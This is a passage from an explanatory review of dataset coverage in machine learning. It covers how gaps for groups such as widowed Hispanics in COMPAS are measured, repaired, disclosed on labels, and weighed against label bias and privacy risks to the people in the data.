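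Combining sources can't help if none of them includes the missing group. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it can also introduce a new skew, because the cheapest plan may take most of its records from one or two sources. A hundred Hispanic women from a single county would meet the required count, but a model would learn little from them about Hispanic women elsewhere.

### Repairing outcomes as well as counts

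A repair based on coverage alone can leave a group with very lopsided outcomes. One version of Adult, a widely used dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census, has 10,771 women, far above any threshold discussed so far. Only 10.9% of them earn more than $50,000, compared with 30.6% of the men. In *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (2025), Scarone, Viola and colleagues, working independently of Jagadish, repair this kind of imbalance by adding real records from other tables, which an analyst might find in public data collections or buy from brokers.

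In a hypothetical example, a bank plans to use the Adult dataset to decide on loans and can find at most 3,000 more high-earning women. Equalizing the shares of men and women who are high earners by adding only these women would take about 3,045, slightly more than the bank can find. If the bank also adds 4,500 low-earning men, the men's share falls and 2,077 women are enough. The required additions can be much larger when there are more groups and outcomes. For a version of the COMPAS dataset with 60,798 rows and three risk levels, the method requires 11,621 new records, of which nearly 8,000 are non-white men with low risk scores.

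Even a dataset of a few people can have equal outcome rates, so equal rates don't guarantee enough data. Scarone, Viola and Miller (2026), in *Data Bias Mitigation under Coverage Constraints & The Price of Fairness*, therefore add coverage to the method as a constraint. The user sets a minimum number of records for each combination of group and outcome, so a group can't be covered only by people with the same outcome. An optimization program then finds the smallest set of additions and deletions that meets these minimums and brings the outcome rates within a chosen tolerance.

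*Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026), the lead author's summary of his doctoral work, describes results without the constraint. When the goal was only to find the smallest dataset with balanced outcomes, the program cut a credit dataset to as few as 24 records, and the accuracy of models trained on it collapsed.

Scarone also reports how much deletions can reduce the number of new records needed. In the full Adult dataset of 48,842 people, non-white women have 70% fewer high incomes than they would at the overall rate. Bringing every group within 5% of that rate takes 4,201 new records if the program can only add records. If it can also delete 1,059 high-earning men, it needs only 1,599 new records, or 62% fewer. Deletion helps partly by lowering the overall share of high earners, which brings it closer to the other groups' rates. But the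 dataset then understates how common high incomes are, which would matter to anyone using it to estimate incomes. The 2025 method avoids this by keeping the overall share of each outcome fixed.

*Chameleon*, which Jagadish co-wrote, uses foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, to generate examples of under-represented groups. This could be far cheaper than finding real people, especially for photographs. Scarone and his coauthors reject invented or altered records for their own method because the result might not correspond to any real individual. That objection is weaker for face detection, where a generated face may help train a program, than for predicting whether defendants will re-offend, where a generated record provides no evidence because it doesn't describe anything a real person did. A coverage count includes real and generated records alike, so a group can reach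 the threshold τ without any new evidence about it.

### Disclosing the gaps that remain

Many analysts can't add data, and even those who can will usually leave the narrower gaps unfilled. Asudeh and colleagues suggest listing poor coverage in a dataset's "nutritional label", a short summary of its contents and weaknesses modelled on food labels. Jagadish had already helped design such a label for rankings in 2018, and in 2019 he and several colleagues presented MithraLabel, a tool that makes these labels for datasets.

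For COMPAS, the label's coverage entry might give λ = 1 and list the broadest gaps, including widowed Hispanics. It would also have to state τ and the attributes checked, because λ depends on both and readers could not interpret it without them.

Publishing the gaps carries some risk. Asudeh and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit poorly covered regions to construct cases that a model will misclassify, and a detailed label would show them where those regions are. But an attacker with a copy of the dataset could find the gaps by running the same search, so withholding the label helps mainly when the dataset is already private.

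The person who chooses a dataset can read its label, but a judge reading a risk score may never see it. A warning attached to each affected prediction could reach the judge. The 2021 work on numerical attributes allows for such warnings, and a list of MUPs would make the same check easy for categories. At τ = 10, any widowed Hispanic defendant would trigger a warning, because COMPAS contains only two widowed Hispanic people. Both had offended several times, and Asudeh and colleagues worry that a tool built on such data might rate every widowed Hispanic woman as highly likely to re-offend. They add that a model with so few examples may instead ignore them and apply patterns learned from other groups. The warning would be the same in both cases, and a person would still have to decide how far to trust the score.

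## Whether a gap in the data makes a model unreliable

The case for measuring coverage has four steps: models make more mistakes about people unlike those in their training data, overall accuracy doesn't reveal those mistakes, counting records by attribute shows where they are likely, and collecting more records reduces them. Jagadish and his co-authors tested parts of this argument in 2019 and 2021, and other researchers have found evidence for and against it.

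### Few examples, more mistakes

Training usually adjusts a model to minimize its average error over all the records. The errors on a group that makes up 1.5% of the records have only 1.5% of the weight in that average, so reducing them lowers the average very little. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on software that scores the work of students learning English, gives this explanation for poor performance on small groups.

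Asudeh and colleagues looked for the effect in COMPAS. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts records through a series of simple questions, to predict from sex, age, race and marital status whether a defendant had re-offended. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women for testing and trained the model five times, on everyone else plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. With none in the training data, the model was right about fewer than half of the 20. Accuracy rose as the researchers added more, but the gains slowed at around 40. They take this slowdown as support for a threshold near 30.

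For their 2021 work on numerical attributes, Asudeh and colleagues ran two tests that show the damage more clearly. In one, a model had to decide whether a point in a picture was on a cat or in the background. It learned from about 11,000 random points, but the researchers had removed every point from a patch around one ear. The model joined the outline on either side of the patch and cut off the ear. It missed 54% of the cat points in the patch, compared with under 5% overall. After the researchers put all the points back, it missed fewer than 2%.

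In the other test, the model predicted the altitude of Danish roads from longitude and latitude. The mean squared error was 714.8 in an area with no training records and close to zero overall. Restoring the records reduced the error in that area to 29. The square root of the error, which is on the same scale as altitude, fell from about 27 to about 5.

The researchers chose that area because its altitude varied a lot, and the missing ear was a part of the outline that a model could not have predicted. They acknowledge that a gap entirely inside the cat's body might have done no harm, since a model could have inferred the right answer from the surrounding points.

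The COMPAS results varied too. When the researchers removed two other groups entirely from the training data, accuracy was 39% for women of "other races" and 59% for men of "other races". The researchers suggest that the men resembled the remaining defendants more closely. They don't give the accuracy for either group with its records included, so it's unclear how much removing the records lowered it.

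Jagadish and his coauthors respond to such cases by treating a gap as a risk, not as proof of a bad model. Someone who has only the training data can't tell whether an empty region contains an ear. They therefore want a warning on any prediction made in such a region, which users can heed or ignore.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, offer a way to estimate how much a gap matters. They model the error on a group as the sum of three terms:

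error ≈ a / n_g^p + b / n^q + c

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group, n is the total number of records, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks only with more records from the group, while the second shrinks with more records from any group. The last term, c, is error that more data can't remove. A gap does most harm when the first term is large. In their skin-lesion data, images of people under 55 did little to improve accuracy on older patients, but images of older patients did improve accuracy on younger ones. The researchers warn that the fitted constants are unstable.

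In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) explain these differences by how similar the groups' embeddings (the network's numerical summaries of records) are. If records with the same outcome have similar embeddings in both groups, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. They prove a limited version of this. Suppose that, for each outcome, the probability of any event differs between the two groups by at most ε. If the embeddings stay fixed and only the final prediction step is retrained, changing the mix of groups changes accuracy on either group by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.05 and no overall change, the limit is 10 percentage points.

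The researchers varied a group's share of the training data from 0 to 100% and kept the total size fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the training data included them. A skin-lesion model lost almost 10% of its accuracy on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. But the researchers had already trained the models on a random sample of the whole dataset, which included the groups they later left out. Effects were up to ten times as strong when they retrained whole models or trained new ones from scratch.

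Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, but kept the group in the test data. They concluded that under-representation causes less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Their groups were broad, such as all women, so the result may not hold for a narrow group such as widowed Hispanics.

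### What overall accuracy conceals

In the COMPAS test, overall accuracy was 76% with every training set, including the one without Hispanic women. This is expected because overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies weighted by size, and Hispanic women are 100 of the 6,889 people in the file. If accuracy on them fell from 76% to 45%, overall accuracy would drop by less than half a percentage point.

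The accuracy figure for Hispanic women is much less certain. With only 20 test cases, each one changes the score by five percentage points. A model that gets nine right scores 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%. Guessing by coin toss would give nine or fewer right answers about 41% of the time. The improvement as the researchers added records is better evidence than any single score.

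Another weakness is that Asudeh and colleagues derived the outcome the model predicted from each person's number of prior offences, whereas a judge wants to know about future ones. The model also used only four demographic attributes. The test shows that a model can do well on average and still fail for one group, but it isn't evidence of how well a real risk tool works for Hispanic women.

Testing each group separately would expose the failure, but a group that is rare in the training data is usually rare in the test data too. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested a model that detects a narrowed heart valve on ultrasound scans. Each of their three test sets had only four or five scans from Black patients. Average accuracy for these patients was 62.7%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 100%. Each test set had about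 50 scans from women, and the interval for them still ran from 62% to 94%.

A coverage count is still possible when a group is too small for a reliable accuracy test. Counting coverage in the test set before measuring accuracy would show which groups have too few cases for a meaningful accuracy figure.

### Whether counts find the right gaps

A count can miss a harmful gap if the threshold is too low. Asudeh and colleagues used a threshold of τ = 10 for COMPAS. A version of the file with only 20 Hispanic women would meet that threshold, although accuracy in their own test was still rising with 20.

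Images may need a far higher threshold. In two experiments by Rolf and colleagues, overall error rose sharply when one group's share of the data fell too low. This happened when animals made up less than 10% of 10,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, and when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of about 4,100 skin images. These shares correspond to roughly 1,000 and 800 pictures, so a threshold of 30 would not have flagged the gap in either case.

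Point coverage can have the opposite problem and flag too much. The flight records left more than 98% of the space uncovered, but when Asudeh and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 flights, all were covered, so the true share of uncovered flights is probably below 1.5%. Most flights have similar values, and the uncovered space consists largely of combinations that rarely occur.

The size of the uncovered region is therefore a poor guide to how many predictions are at risk. Warnings on individual predictions work better, because ordinary flights would trigger very few. Warnings would become more common if flights began to differ from those in the training data, which is when users would need them.

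Counting examples also can't reveal gaps in attributes that nobody recorded. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. A program sorted the test images into 15 groups by their visual features and the model's predictions, without using the recorded attributes. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and type of image. One of the groups with the lowest accuracy had many patients with pacemakers, and the researchers couldn't fully explain several others.

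However, the comparison overstates the difference. The 61% comes from a group where the model labelled nearly every image positive, and the program could pick out this group because it used those labels. Without that group, the range is 76% to 92%, about as wide as the range for recorded groups. The pacemaker problem remains, and a search by sex, age and race would not have found it.

The discovered groups reflected how the images were taken more than who the patients were. Alloula and colleagues found something similar when they adapted two large X-ray models. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, whereas balancing by view or procedure raised average accuracy across groups by about three percentage points. Coverage can also be measured on non-demographic attributes, so a hospital could count its X-rays by view, but someone first has to suspect that the view matters and record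 it.

Counting a group's members also doesn't show which of them are in the data. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), researchers trained face-recognition models on only half of the people from one ethnic group, choosing either the most or the least representative half. The choice made a difference of nearly three percentage points for African faces, even though the number of people was the same.

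### Whether more records help

Asudeh and colleagues present Amazon's hiring software as an example of poor coverage. The program, which Amazon never used in production, marked down women who applied. The authors blame training data with "so few successful women in it". The number could have been small because few women applied, or because recruiters rejected women who would have done well.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the case as historical bias because the data were accurate. Its example of representation bias is a 2018 test in which commercial face classifiers misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

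The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If few women applied, more applications from women could help. If recruiters were biased, more applications judged by the same recruiters would only give the model more examples of their bias. A coverage count ignores outcomes, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Ceccon and colleagues simulated biased decisions by changing some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones. They found that this could do far more damage than missing records, especially when other attributes revealed who belonged to the group. Asudeh and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels for a minority can also make a model perform badly.

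Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose a remedy that doesn't require adding records. Their model scores applicants on criteria that experts defined as relevant, which gives it fewer clues to past prejudice than the full application would.

Even when the labels are sound, equal numbers may not be enough. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied models that label the objects in photographs. They trained a second program to guess from those labels whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. They then compared how well it guessed from the model's labels with how well it could guess from correct labels, to which they had added random errors so that both sets were equally accurate. The difference measures how much a model exaggerates the link between gender and objects.

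For one large photo collection, the difference was 9.9 percentage points before the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women for each object, and 10.4 afterwards. They suspect that unlabelled details are responsible. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes and are more often photographed with women, a model may associate cooking with women even when equal numbers of men and women cook. Balancing did lower the second program's success rate from 70% to 63%, but it left only about a quarter of the photographs, which made the model less accurate.

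In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues trained models on 89 mixes of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. Accuracy was most even across the four groups when the training data were 25% African and 75% Asian. Average accuracy was highest when they were 75% African and 25% Caucasian. A coverage check would have flagged both mixes, since each lacked two of the four groups. Much of what a model learns about telling faces apart seems to carry over from one group to another.

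Extra records can even make a model worse. Rolf and colleagues improved a skin-cancer model by removing 7,401 of its 16,965 training images, which all came from one study and were all benign. On images from the other studies, the model's AUROC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.890 to 0.905. But they also note that after the 2018 test of face classifiers, companies reduced errors, and often raised overall accuracy, by gathering more images of the groups their products had failed on.

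Results from 2025 and 2026 help explain when extra records work. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets with controlled mixes of sex and age. Differences in accuracy between men and women came mainly from imbalance in the data, so changing the mix could reduce them. Differences between age groups did not come mainly from imbalance, since the models were most accurate on younger patients whatever the mix.

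Some groups are harder to learn about because their members vary more. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026), a study of speech recognition, training only on adults mostly helped with adults' speech, while training only on children didn't help with any group's speech, even children's. The researchers attribute this to greater variation in children's speech.

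Records from other groups can also be valuable. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained hate-speech detectors on examples about one target group at a time. This improved detection for all 12 groups tested, to an average F1 score of 55.6%. (F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of cases it flags that are correct.) A detector trained on about 67,000 examples covering 34 groups reached 79.9%. It had both far more data and more variety, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

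Other recent work supports filling gaps. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), models trained on a face dataset designed to fill demographic gaps had more even accuracy across groups, but slightly lower overall accuracy, than models trained on two standard datasets.

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), researchers added 40,000 generated scans, balanced across demographic groups, to 58,499 real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the average score across ten sex and age groups rose from 0.78 to 0.85, and the worst group's score from 0.17 to 0.33. With only 500 real scans, the same addition made the results worse. Generated data may therefore be least reliable when real records are scarcest, which is when an analyst would most want it.

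### Risks to the people in the data

Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, argues in *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that collecting more records can harm the people they describe, even if it improves the model. Disabilities are so varied, she says, that some groups may always be too small for a model to learn from. People with rare combinations of characteristics are also easy to identify. Even in data without names, migration background, sexual orientation and health status may together be enough. Many disabled people have good reasons to keep such information private, and a service that requires it for access leaves them little choice.

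These objections apply to coverage because searching for maximal uncovered patterns means looking for rare combinations of attributes. The COMPAS dataset has two records of widowed Hispanics, eight short of the threshold τ = 10. Adding eight more would make the first two people harder to single out by race and marital status, but it would also expose eight more people's details. Warnings on uncertain predictions avoid this problem because they require no new records.

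Duell-Piening thinks the evidence that disability data reduce bias is too weak to justify the intrusion of collecting them. The improvement in commercial face classifiers on darker-skinned women shows that targeted collection can work. But darker-skinned women are a large group with visible features in common, so that result may not carry over to disabilities that are rare and differ widely from person to person.

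Parthasarathy and Katzman, in *Bringing Power In*, describe how one attempt to fill a gap went wrong. A Google contractor paid homeless Black men in Atlanta a few dollars each to play with a phone, which photographed them without their informed consent. They add that accurate face recognition can also be unjust, since cities have used it to police public housing, where many residents are Black. Better coverage of Black faces would make that surveillance more effective.
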